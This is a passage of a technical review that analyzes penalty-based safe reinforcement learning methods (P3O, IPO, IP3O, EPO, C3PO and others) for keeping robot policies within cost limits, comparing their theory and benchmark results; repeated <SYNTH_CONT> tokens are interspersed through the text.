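The two parts have the same value and the same slope, $\tau$, where they meet. If $\tau$ exceeds $\lambda^*$, the policy settles at the same margin as under IPO with $t=\tau$. If $\tau$ is below $\lambda^*$, the linear part is too shallow to keep the policy within the limit, as with a hinge whose coefficient is too small. At $\tau=20$, the penalty acts like P3O's with $\kappa=20$ outside the limit and lowers reward by 0.05 inside it. Because $\tau$ sets both the bias and the strength of recovery, reducing the bias also makes the penalty steeper for an unsafe policy.

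Yang and colleagues also give the policy an extra reward near the boundary for exploring actions that strongly affect the cost. Their bound on the loss is $1/\tau$ per constraint plus a term from this extra reward.

### Smoothing the kink

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024), in *P2BPO*, blame the hinge's sudden start for oscillation around the limit. They replace it with the softplus function,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta g}\big),$$

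whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. They call the penalty permeable because a little of it leaks below the limit. The leak shrinks as $\beta$ grows, and for very large $\beta$ the function is almost a hinge.

The method is also meant to have a coefficient $\chi$ that starts low and changes by the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier. But $\chi$ doesn't appear in the published objective, and the pseudocode updates $\chi$ and then takes a gradient step on a loss that doesn't contain it. Without the coefficient, the weight on cost stays below 1 whatever the value of $\beta$, so in the two-action problem, where the multiplier is 2, the best policy always chooses the costly action. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that the missing coefficient may explain the very high costs they saw when testing the method.

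Dey and colleagues prove that the optimum of their penalized loss exceeds that of the constrained problem by at most $\ln 2/\beta$ per constraint. This follows because the penalty at the constrained optimum is at most that much. However, the bound is one-sided, so a penalized loss far below the constrained optimum also satisfies it. In the two-action problem with a large $\beta$, always choosing the costly action gives a penalized loss of about −2.25, while the constrained optimum is −1.5. The theorem holds, although the policy's cost is four times the limit.

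If we put $\chi$ back into the loss, the policy settles at

$$g=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\lambda^*}{\chi-\lambda^*}.$$

This resembles the effect of sampling noise on the hinge. With $\lambda^*=2$, the policy's cost ends $3/\beta$ above the limit at $\chi=2.1$, on the limit at $\chi=4$, and $2.2/\beta$ below it at $\chi=20$. The update rule leaves $\chi$ unchanged only when the cost is at the limit, so $\chi$ would have to settle at $2\lambda^*$. The complete method would then recover the constrained optimum, but by adapting the penalty coefficient rather than keeping it fixed.

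#### An incentive below the limit

Incrementally Penalized PPO, or IP3O, the method of Hazra and colleagues, leaves the hinge unchanged above the limit and adds an incentive below it. Its penalty is $\eta$ times

$$\text{CELU}(g)=\begin{cases}g & \text{if } g\ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{g/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } g<0.\end{cases}$$

Below the limit the function is negative, so it rewards the policy for keeping the cost down. Hazra and colleagues made this reward level off at $\alpha$ so that the policy has little reason to go far below the limit. A leaky hinge, which has a small constant slope below the limit, would keep rewarding further reductions. They also rejected a simpler exponential function because its slope jumps at the limit unless $\alpha=1$.

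Nothing in the incentive they call adaptive is learned. The weight on cost, which is $\eta e^{g/\alpha}$ below the limit, changes only with the cost, and $\alpha$ is fixed by hand. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for running robots with a speed limit, 0.1 for navigation and 1 for a third set of tasks.

Their Theorem 1 claims that the method recovers the constrained optimum whenever $\eta$ is at least the largest multiplier. The slope below the limit rules this out. Setting the weight equal to $\lambda^*$ gives

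$$g=-\alpha\ln\frac{\eta}{\lambda^*},$$

so any $\eta$ strictly above $\lambda^*$ leaves the policy below a binding limit. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=4$, the policy in the two-action problem chooses B with probability 0.18 instead of 0.25, and with $\eta=20$ it almost never does. Repeating the update doesn't help, because the weight is the same function of cost each time. Only $\eta=\lambda^*$ puts the optimum at the limit, which is the guess that an exact penalty is supposed to make unnecessary.

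The error may still be acceptable. If $\eta$ is ten times the multiplier and $\alpha=0.5$, the policy settles 1.15 below its limit, which is less than 5% of the limit of 25 that Hazra and colleagues used.

Their worst-case error bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\eta\sum_i\left[\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_{C_i}}{1-\gamma}+|\alpha\log h|\right],$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_{C_i}$ are the largest average advantages in any state. The first two terms cover the use of the old policy's states, as in P3O's Theorem 2. But IP3O's loss divides the average cost advantage by $1-\gamma$, so the cost term should have $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator.

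The last term accounts for the incentive. The parameter $h$ sets a cutoff below which the incentive stops growing, and the term becomes infinite as $h$ goes to zero. Hazra and colleagues didn't need the cutoff in practice, so the bound gives no guarantee for the version they tested. CELU never differs from the hinge by more than $\alpha$, which gives a much simpler bound of $\eta\alpha$ per constraint on how much the incentive changes the loss.

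### A steeper penalty for larger violations

The hinge's weight on cost doesn't grow with the violation. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, consider this too weak for a policy far over its limit. Their method, EPO, mixes a hinge with a quadratic penalty:

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\Big(\alpha\,g^++(1-\alpha)(g^+)^2\Big),\qquad g^+=\max(0,g).$$

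The algorithm scales $g$ by its spread in the current data, then sets $\alpha$ to 1 for violations up to 0.5, to 0.5 for violations up to 1, and to 0 beyond that. The square becomes steeper than the straight line at 0.5 and higher than it at 1. The networks estimate the linear and squared excess costs, while the algorithm adjusts $\alpha$ after each round of data collection, so the mix isn't learned in training, despite the name "Penalty Metric Network".

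Gao and colleagues prove that the solutions approach the constrained optimum as $\mu$ goes to zero, so that the coefficient $1/\mu$ grows without bound. For $\alpha=1$ they also prove the classical hinge result, that the penalty is exact at a finite coefficient above the largest multiplier. In the convex case, Han and Mangasarian's rule makes the penalty exact for any positive $\alpha$ if $\alpha/\mu$ exceeds that multiplier. Only the purely quadratic penalty needs an infinite coefficient, and EPO doesn't use that penalty near the limit.

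The program uses a smoother penalty, however. It replaces $g^+$ with $\ln(1+e^g)$ and multiplies the result by $e^g/\mu$, treating that factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. Near the limit, the weight on cost is then

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{e^{2g}}{1+e^g},$$

which is positive even for a safe policy. If the multiplier is 2 in the scaled units, the policy settles at the limit when $1/\mu=4$, 1.0 below it when $1/\mu=20$, and 1.9 below it when $1/\mu=100$. Shrinking $\mu$, as the convergence theorem requires, therefore moves the smoothed optimum further from the constrained one. Gao and colleagues say that the practical policy converges to the feasible region, which is compatible with this, but a policy can be feasible and much too cautious.

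The penalty is defined for any starting policy and gets steeper as the violation grows. How much this speeds up recovery depends on the step size, because clipping limits the effect of even a very large cost weight in a single update. EPO's printed loss also takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped cost terms instead of the maximum, so the penalty no longer discourages a costly action once its probability ratio exceeds the upper clipping limit.

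### C3PO's receding threshold

Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization, or C3PO, keeps P3O's hinge and changes where it starts. Let $b=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ be the current policy's remaining cost budget, and let $\mathbb{A}_C(\pi)$ be the predicted change in cost, in the same units. The penalty that Milosevic and colleagues use is

$$\kappa\max\big\{0,\;\mathbb{A}_C(\pi)-\min(b,\,wb)\big\},\qquad 0<w<1.$$

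P3O lets an update use the whole budget before the penalty begins. C3PO lets it use only the fraction $w$, and then measures the budget again. With $w=0.05$ and a budget of 10, the first three updates can raise the cost by these amounts:

| Update | Budget before | Allowed increase | Budget left if fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.475 | 9.025 |
| 3 | 9.025 | 0.451 | 8.574 |

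The total increase is about 1.43. The remaining budget after $k$ updates is $10\times0.95^k$, so the policy can use half of the initial budget after 14 updates and 90% after 45. The policy never reaches the limit, but the gap shrinks toward zero, while IPO's gap stays at $1/(t\lambda^*)$ however long training lasts.

At the fork, a robot with a cost of 8 and a limit of 10 has a remaining budget of 2. One fully minimized P3O update raises its cost to 10, while C3PO stops the increase at 8.1.

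The setting $w$ is a true fraction of the budget only if the budget and the advantages have the same units. OmniSafe's P3O combines the undiscounted budget for a whole episode with per-step advantages. If a program did the same with $w=0.05$ and 1,000-step episodes, it would allow an increase of 0.05 times the budget per step, or 50 times the budget over the episode.

#### From a barrier to a hinge

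The rule comes from C-TRPO, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers that builds the cost limit into the trust region. C-TRPO adds a barrier term to the KL divergence, so that policies near the limit count as further away. For a safe current policy, the term is

$$D_B=-u-\ln(1-u),\qquad u=\frac{\mathbb{A}_C(\pi)}{b}.$$

The term $D_B$ is zero when the cost doesn't change and becomes infinite when the update would use the whole budget. C3PO starts from the related problem of maximizing the reward advantage with separate caps on $D_B$ and the KL divergence.

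Proposition 3.2 turns the cap on $D_B$ into a linear one. For updates that raise the cost, $D_B$ increases with $u$, so requiring $D_B\le\delta_B$ is the same as requiring $u\le w$, where $w$ solves

$$-w-\ln(1-w)=\delta_B.$$

Since $D_B$ depends only on the fraction $u$, the same $w$ applies to every budget. A cap of $\delta_B=0.0013$ corresponds to $w=0.05$, and a cap of 0.19 to $w=0.5$. We can choose $w$ directly. By the theorem for convex problems, the hinge then enforces the linear cap exactly if $\kappa$ exceeds the update's multiplier.

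The equivalence holds only for updates that don't lower the cost. $D_B$ also rises when the cost falls, so with $\delta_B=0.0013$ an update in the barrier version can't reduce the cost by more than about 5.2% of the budget. C3PO allows any reduction within the KL limit, which is an advantage for safety. The two methods can therefore pass through different policies during training.

#### The central path

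For each strength of a barrier, there is a policy that maximizes the reward plus the barrier. As the strength goes to zero, these policies trace a curve, called the central path, that ends at the constrained optimum. IPO with a fixed $t$ targets one point on such a curve. An interior-point method would follow the curve by gradually raising $t$, which weakens the barrier.

Milosevic and colleagues argue that a trust region with a barrier follows the central path without a schedule for the barrier's strength. When the steps are very small, C-TRPO's updates become a continuous flow in the shares of time that the policy spends on each state and action. The constrained problem is a linear program in these shares, and such flows follow the central path by a known theorem. At time $t$, the policy is optimal for the problem with a barrier of strength $1/t$.

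We can check this in the two-action problem if we keep only the barrier part of the distance. If training starts at $p=0$, the margin $m$ shrinks at rate $2m^2$, which gives $m=1/(4+2t)$. Maximizing the reward minus $1/t$ times the barrier distance from the starting policy gives the same margin. The margin is 0.042 at $t=10$ and 0.0049 at $t=100$, so the bias approaches zero as training continues.

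The practical benefit should come from avoiding the limit early in training. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a neural network that reaches the limit too soon is more likely to get stuck at a policy that is safe but earns little reward. They illustrate this with a sketch of a curved constraint surface but do not prove it. The flow theorem covers finite problems and infinitesimal steps, so it does not directly apply to C3PO, which takes finite steps with clipped ratios and noisy estimates. C3PO approximates how fast a barrier method would approach the limit, which is a weaker property than staying on the central path.

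#### Choosing the coefficient

A receding threshold can require a larger $\kappa$ than P3O does. In the earlier example, actions A, C and B have rewards of 1, 2.6 and 3 and costs of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the limit is 0.75, the best policy mixes C and B, so the multiplier of the whole problem is 0.8. A policy that starts at A, however, gains 3.2 units of reward per unit of cost until it reaches C. With $\kappa=2$, P3O's hinge is exact for the whole problem because 2 exceeds 0.8, but C3PO's threshold wouldn't slow the policy down until it reached C, because 2 is less than 3.2. The policy would still respect the limit, but it wouldn't approach it gradually.

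The algorithm allows $\kappa$ to change between updates, and the experiments used a linear schedule with $\kappa=30$ and $w=0.05$. Milosevic and colleagues recommend scheduling for tasks in which only the final policy has to be safe, since a low coefficient leaves more freedom to explore. This freedom conflicts with the central-path argument, which needs the threshold to hold from the start. For example, if $\kappa$ rose linearly from 0 to 30 over 500 updates, it would stay below a multiplier of 2 for the first 33 updates, which is most of the time in which the threshold would otherwise have been releasing the budget.

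#### Starting over the limit

For an unsafe policy, $b$ is negative and $\min(b,wb)=b$, so the hinge is the same as P3O's. Without the minimum, a policy 10 over its limit would only have to reduce its cost by 0.5 per update to avoid the penalty. C-TRPO's barrier is undefined for unsafe policies, so it has to switch to a recovery phase that ignores reward and minimizes cost, but C3PO doesn't need this phase. Setting $w=1$ gives P3O for safe policies too.

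A policy that begins over the limit gains little from the receding threshold at first. It approaches the limit from outside, where the budget is zero, so it still reaches the constraint surface early. Gao and colleagues describe the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks as having unsafe initial policies, so starting over the limit is common.

### A separate hinge for every state

The methods above limit an average, so a dangerous state can be offset by safe ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, who include several of P3O's authors, instead apply the hinge in each state. They minimize

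$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\kappa\max\big\{0,\;Q_C(s,\pi(s))-\delta\big\}\Big],$$

where $Q$ and $Q_C$ are the expected discounted reward and cost from taking the policy's action in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The states come from stored data, and the loss has no probability ratios or clipping, so this is an exact penalty outside PPO.

They chose this form because a limit near zero on the total cost of a long episode gives little information about which action caused a violation. A limit on the cost of each step would miss actions that make a later accident unavoidable. Their limit on future cost is $\delta=0.1$, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step. At $\gamma=0.99$, this rules out an accident that is certain to happen within 229 steps. It still allows a 27% chance of a single accident 100 steps ahead, which has a discounted cost of just under 0.1.

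Each state now has its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, and $\kappa$ has to exceed all of them. Suppose braking fully costs a robot 1 unit of reward, and partial braking costs proportionally less:

| State | $Q_C$ without braking | $Q_C$ with full braking | Multiplier | Result with $\kappa=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Brakes at 80%, meets the limit |
| Wet floor | 0.15 | 0.05 | 10 | Doesn't brake, 0.05 over the limit |
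| Ice | 0.5 | 0.45 | infinite | Doesn't brake, 0.4 over the limit |

On ice, no action meets the limit, so no finite coefficient can be exact. The robot brakes there only if $\kappa$ is above 20. An average constraint may still be feasible, because the robot can compensate elsewhere or avoid the ice, but neither helps if the limit must hold in every state.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier may be infinite in critically dangerous states. They use a fixed $\kappa=5$ and add a second stage that corrects the network's action before the robot carries it out, taking up to 20 small steps in the direction that lowers $Q_C$. This helps on the wet floor, where a safe action exists but the policy missed it because the coefficient was too small. On ice, the correction can only reduce the danger. It also makes choosing an action about five times slower.

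On a task in which a four-legged robot must obey a speed limit, the learning curves were almost identical for all sufficiently large values of $\kappa$ tested, as exactness predicts, although the second stage may have hidden some of the differences.

| Method | Constrained optimum at a finite setting? | At an infeasible policy | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Yes, in the convex case, if $\kappa>\lambda^*$ | Constant weight $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ |
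| IPO | No, loses up to $1/t$ of reward per constraint | Undefined | $t$ |
| Extended log barrier | No, same bias with $t=\tau$ | Constant weight $\tau$ | $\tau$, settings for the extra reward |
| P2BPO, published loss | Only if $\lambda^*=0.5$ | Weight below 1 | $\beta$ |
| EPO, theory | Yes, if $\alpha/\mu>\lambda^*$ | Weight grows with the violation | $\mu$ and its schedule, $\alpha$ in three regions |
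| EPO, smoothed program | Not in general | Weight grows with the violation | Same as above |
| IP3O | Only if $\eta=\lambda^*$ | Constant weight $\eta$ | $\eta$, $\alpha$ |
| C3PO | Approached over many updates | Same hinge as P3O | $\kappa$ or its schedule, $w$ |
| Hinge in every state | Yes, if $\kappa$ exceeds every $\lambda(s)$ | Constant weight $\kappa$, then a correction | $\kappa$, $\delta$, number and size of correction steps |

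## Experiments in simulation and on robots

In a convex problem, every penalty coefficient $\kappa$ above the optimal Lagrange multiplier gives the same solution. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained on noisy data, so only experiments can show how well a fixed $\kappa$ works. In its first tests, in 2022, P3O earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO while keeping its cost at about the limit. When Milosevic and colleagues reran it on other tasks in 2025, it usually stayed under the limit but earned very little reward on navigation tasks.

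### P3O's first tests

Zhang and colleagues used two main tasks, each with one limit. In AntCircle, a version of the Ant-Circle task described earlier, the circle has a radius of 10, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends more than 3 units from the center line. The limit is 50 per 1,000-step episode, so the robot may spend 5% of its time outside the safe region. In PointGather, a simple wheel-less robot collects apples and should avoid bombs on a map with eight of each. Each bomb adds a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.5, or one bomb every two episodes. A bomb also lowers the reward by 1, so even plain PPO learns to avoid some of them, and the hinge only has to add the rest of the penalty.

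Every algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. P3O used $\kappa=20$. PPO-Lagrangian started with a multiplier of 1 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.05. The comparison also included CPO and FOCOPS, a method that first solves for the best policy without regard to the network and then fits the network to it. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
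|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |

P3O scored 34% higher than PPO-Lagrangian on AntCircle and 31% higher on PointGather. The paper reports these gains as 24% and 23%, apparently because it divides the difference by P3O's score instead of the baseline's. Measured against the baseline's score, P3O's gains are 18% and 47% over CPO, and 9% and 46% over FOCOPS. The intervals for P3O and FOCOPS overlap on AntCircle, so the five seeds don't clearly show which is better there.

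The AntCircle result partly reflects how much of the allowed cost each method used. P3O ended about 4 below the limit and PPO-Lagrangian about 22 below. An adaptive multiplier keeps falling while the cost is below the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier probably hadn't settled by the end of training. A lower starting value or a different learning rate might have closed some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues say that PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to both settings, but they list only one value for each.

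PointGather is the fairer comparison, because both methods ended almost exactly at the limit. P3O still earned 31% more reward, so it was better at finding a good policy on this task with these settings. The exactness of its penalty can't explain the difference, because an exact penalty and a converged multiplier have the same optimal policy.

Zhang and colleagues also ran P3O, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal, a Safety Gym task in which a robot has to reach a target without entering hazards, with a constraint limit of 25. By their account, CPO achieves a high return only by exceeding the limit, while P3O improves the return and stays within it. Later results for P3O on a task of that name, discussed below, are much worse.

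#### Changing the coefficient and the limit

Zhang and colleagues also varied $\kappa$ and found that training was stable over a wide range, though they report only learning curves, not a table of final scores. If the penalty is exact, results should be stable for coefficients above the threshold, but the optimizer could also produce this stability. When $\kappa$ is large and the hinge is active, the cost term dominates the gradient. Doubling $\kappa$ then mostly makes the gradient longer, and Adam's rescaling removes much of that difference. The curves could therefore coincide even if the policy never settled at the hinge's kink.

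In a second sweep on AntCircle, they varied the cost limit. P3O converged close to each limit, while the baselines were too cautious and overshot more on the way down. The sweep indirectly tests the threshold. The best reward is a concave function of the limit, so tightening the limit can raise the multiplier but never lower it. If $\kappa$ stayed at 20 throughout, meeting the tightest limit suggests that 20 was large enough for all of them. To locate the threshold, they would also have had to test a coefficient that was too small and check that it failed where the theory predicts.

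### Two limits and several agents

A second cost makes $\kappa$ harder to choose, because a common coefficient has to exceed the larger of the two multipliers. In Zhang and colleagues' Navigation task, the robot earns reward for getting closer to a target. It incurs one cost for entering hazards, with a limit of 25, and another for hitting pillars, with a limit of 20. They trained plain PPO and three versions of P3O: one with only the hazard penalty, one with only the pillar penalty, and one with both.

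With a penalty for only one limit, the robot met that limit and broke the other, so P3O had to enforce both. With both penalties, the robot met both limits, but its return was lower than in the other three versions.

The two penalties also became active at different times. At the start of training, the robot broke the hazard limit but hardly ever touched a pillar, because random movement rarely took it that far. As it learned to move faster, the pillars became harder to avoid. A hinge can respond within one update, whereas an adaptive multiplier for the pillars would have stayed near zero at first and then needed time to grow. Whether this delay would have mattered here is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test a multiplier method on this task.

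They also tested a multi-agent version, MAP3O, on a task called Simple Spread. Three agents have to reach three destinations in 25 steps, and the team incurs a cost of 1 when any two of them collide. The cost limit is 0.5 per episode. Each agent acts only on its own observations, but during training its value functions used either those observations alone or all the agents' observations. Both versions improved the reward while limiting collisions, but the version with shared observations got a higher reward and met the limit more strictly. That makes sense for a hinge penalty, since the loss depends on predicted future cost and collisions are hard to predict without the other agents' positions.

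The only baseline in this test was multi-agent PPO without a limit. Hazra and colleagues later compared MAP3O with a multi-agent version of IP3O, their method with an incentive below the limit. They used MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which several vehicles must avoid crashes and stay on the road. After 2,000 training episodes, both methods and multi-agent PPO earned similar collective rewards. They treated reward as the main objective and used safety to support it, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well either penalty enforces a limit.

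### The 2025 rerun on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues compared P3O with their own C3PO and several other methods on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite. Four are navigation tasks, and four are locomotion tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit was 25 in each task, and every algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. P3O used its inventors' recommended settings. C3PO, which moves the start of the hinge toward the limit as training proceeds, used $\kappa=30$.

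Each entry in the table gives the reward and then the cost of the final policy, averaged over the seeds:

| Task | P3O | C3PO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control | PPO, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3122 / 21.2 | 3043 / 15.0 | 3210 / 28.9 | 3205 / 26.2 | 5402 / 887 |
| HalfCheetah | 3020 / 27.0 | 2458 / 13.3 | 3033 / 23.2 | 3036 / 26.5 | 6583 / 976 |
| Humanoid | 5492 / 4.2 | 5389 / 1.2 | 5814 / 12.7 | 5877 / 20.3 | 6138 / 783 |
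| Hopper | 1633 / 14.6 | 1674 / 9.9 | 240 / 38.8 | 1657 / 18.6 | 1810 / 435 |
| CarButton | 0.2 / 40.9 | 2.3 / 53.4 | 0.3 / 39.2 | −1.2 / 23.8 | 18.2 / 378 |
| PointGoal | 5.7 / 17.1 | 23.8 / 37.9 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 6.1 / 21.8 | 26.6 / 50.7 |
| RacecarCircle | 0.9 / 13.1 | 25.9 / 5.0 | 30.9 / 31.7 | 8.1 / 33.3 | 40.8 / 200 |
| PointPush | 0.7 / 14.1 | 4.5 / 20.2 | 0.6 / 18.2 | 1.0 / 22.8 | 0.9 / 42.9 |

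P3O's average cost met the limit on six of the eight tasks, compared with five for PID control and four for PPO-Lagrangian. This is a good result given that P3O's penalty coefficient was not tuned for these tasks. Its rewards were also competitive on locomotion, and on Ant its reward was the highest among the methods that met the limit.

P3O did much worse on navigation. On PointGoal and RacecarCircle, its reward was the lowest of the eight algorithms tested. Its cost was often well below the limit, as the model of a noisy hinge predicts, but that can't explain rewards this low. On PointGoal, C-TRPO, the trust-region method that C3PO is based on, earned 19.3 at a cost of 23.3. A robot that used C-TRPO's policy in 73% of episodes and stood still in the rest would earn about 14 at a cost of 17, if standing still has zero reward and cost. P3O earned 5.7 at that cost. On RacecarCircle, C3PO earned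 25.9 at a lower cost than P3O, which earned 0.9.

So P3O didn't find the best policy for the cost it incurred, possibly because the penalty was too strong early in training. Many navigation runs begin with a policy over the limit, so the full $\kappa$ applies to cost from the first update. The robot may then learn to avoid hazards before it learns to reach the target, and settle on a policy that earns little reward. C3PO's better results fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because C3PO differs from P3O in both its moving threshold and its coefficient schedule, and Milosevic and colleagues don't report a run that changes only one of them.

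The C3PO paper concludes that C3PO consistently gets higher reward than earlier PPO penalty methods and respects the cost limits more strictly. The results on individual tasks are less clear. C3PO and P3O each met the limit on six tasks, and C3PO exceeded it by more than P3O on CarButton. P3O got higher reward on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, although its cost on HalfCheetah was 2 over the limit. C3PO's higher rewards were mainly on the navigation tasks, and its reward of 23.8 on PointGoal came with a cost about 50% over the limit.

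C3PO's costs also don't closely follow its theory. With $w=0.05$, a policy that uses its full allowance in each update would have less than 1% of the initial budget left after 100 updates. On Humanoid, however, C3PO ended at a cost of 1.2 against a limit of 25, even though PID control earned about 500 more reward by using most of the allowed cost.

#### Where the cutoff falls

For each task, Milosevic and colleagues name as winner the method with the highest reward among those whose average cost is below 25. No method stands out by this rule, since C3PO and PID control each win two tasks, and P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, C-TRPO and CPO win one each.

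The rule also turns small differences in cost into large differences in rank. If the cutoff were 30 instead of 25, the winner would change on four of the eight tasks: PPO-Lagrangian would replace P3O on Ant, PID control would win on HalfCheetah by 3 points out of about 3,000, and CPO would win on Hopper and PointGoal. A cost of 28 is a real violation, and a strict cutoff is reasonable when the limit matters. But with five seeds and costs that vary by several units between runs, a method can go from first place to disqualified without any change in how it works.

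### Later comparisons with adaptive and other penalties

In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO, their method with a multiplier and a slope-dependent correction, on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. They ran P3O and ten other methods as baselines in OmniSafe, with five seeds, 10 million steps and a constraint limit of 25. P3O again used $\kappa=20$. They scored each method by its interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the values) over the last 100 epochs.

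Hopper gives a direct comparison between a fixed coefficient and several adaptive ones:

| Method on Hopper | Reward | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 1692 ± 70 | 7.1 |
| PID control | 1579 ± 352 | 21.4 |
| P3O | 1255 ± 246 | 24.4 |
| APPO | 1230 ± 306 | 23.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 607 ± 475 | 22.6 |

P3O earned about twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but less than CSPO and PID control. The wide interval for PPO-Lagrangian suggests that the policy learned to hop in some runs and failed in others. Milosevic and colleagues also found P3O far ahead of PPO-Lagrangian and slightly behind PID control on this task.

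P3O's cost on Hopper, however, was 14.6 in the earlier study and 24.4 in this one, although both used the recommended coefficient. This fits the earlier point that the effect of a given $\kappa$ depends on the implementation.

CSPO did well overall, and Belouadah and colleagues report that it beat every baseline on the navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, however, it earned a reward of 2,008, less than FOCOPS (2,871) and C-TRPO (2,749), with all three within the cost limit. On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more than CSPO (27.7 compared with 27.1), but its cost of 26.8 exceeded the limit, so its result doesn't count as a win.

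#### Other penalty shapes in practice

In the same table, IPO's average cost exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, by amounts ranging from 0.6 on Swimmer to 9.7 on CarButton. In theory, its logarithmic barrier keeps the policy strictly inside the limit. But the barrier is undefined for a policy over the limit, and training on navigation tasks often begins with such a policy, so the theory doesn't apply to much of this training.

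EPO, the method of Gao and colleagues, was too cautious on locomotion. Its costs on Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah and Hopper were between 11 and 14, about half the limit. This fits the earlier calculation for its smoothed penalty, which still puts weight on cost when the policy is safe. But EPO's costs were within 1 of the limit on all four navigation tasks, so the penalty doesn't always make the policy this cautious.

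Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with OmniSafe's P3O on three groups of tasks, all with a limit of 25. On locomotion with a speed limit, they found that IP3O got higher returns than P3O and IPO within the limit. They attribute the difference to the sharp change of gradient at the limit in the other two penalties. Their experiments don't isolate this cause, because IP3O and P3O also differ in other ways, and OmniSafe's P3O rarely reaches the point where its gradient changes during an update.

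On the navigation tasks, IP3O earned much more reward but often broke the limit, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to their low $\alpha$ of 0.1. In the third group, where small robots circle or collect objects near boundaries, they used $\alpha=1$. IP3O followed the limits more closely than the other methods there, but lost some reward.

They also varied $\alpha$ on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. The direction of this effect agrees with the formula for where IP3O settles, in which the margin below the limit is proportional to $\alpha$, so a smaller $\alpha$ leaves less room for noise. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.5 made little difference to safety.

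#### How fast the methods recover

Belouadah and colleagues measured how many epochs (20,000 steps each) each violation lasted, because the average cost at the end of training does not show how long a policy stays over the limit.

| Epochs to recover | CSPO | APPO | PID control | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
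| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 20.7 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks. APPO, which also adds a quadratic term to the loss, was faster on eight and about equal on PointButton, and PID control was faster on seven. CSPO was the fastest method on six tasks and APPO on the other three. These results support the argument that a plain multiplier responds too slowly, and they are better evidence for PID control than its mixed final scores.

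Faster recovery didn't guarantee more reward or mean that violations were rare. On PointGoal, PID control earned a reward of 6.4 in this study, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8. CSPO exceeded the cost limit in about 66 of 500 epochs on PointGoal and in more than 100 on most of the other tasks, although its average cost at the end met the limit on all nine tasks.

CSPO recovered more slowly where the constraint was steep because, by design, it makes weaker corrections there. On Humanoid, recovery took 6.2 epochs in the steepest regions and 2.3 in the flattest, with about the same reward in both.

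The recovery table covers only methods with multipliers, so it has no figures for P3O. That is unfortunate, because a fixed hinge takes effect without a multiplier having to rise first and should have its clearest advantage in recovery.

### The same algorithm with different scores

The two Safety Gymnasium studies have six tasks in common, which lets us check how well their results for PPO-Lagrangian agree:

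| PPO-Lagrangian, reward / cost | Milosevic and colleagues | Belouadah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3210 / 28.9 | 3134 / 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 3033 / 23.2 | 1841 / 24.6 |
| Humanoid | 5814 / 12.7 | 6415 / 25.5 |
| Hopper | 240 / 38.8 | 607 / 22.6 |
| CarButton | 0.3 / 39.2 | 0.5 / 25.8 |
| PointGoal | 9.4 / 22.5 | 21.8 / 22.0 |

On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian earned more than twice as much reward in one study as in the other, at almost the same cost. Other methods scored about the same in both studies: C-TRPO earned 19.3 each time, PID control 6.1 and 6.4, and CPO 20.4 and 22.6. A different version of the task is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and something about the PPO-Lagrangian runs must have differed.

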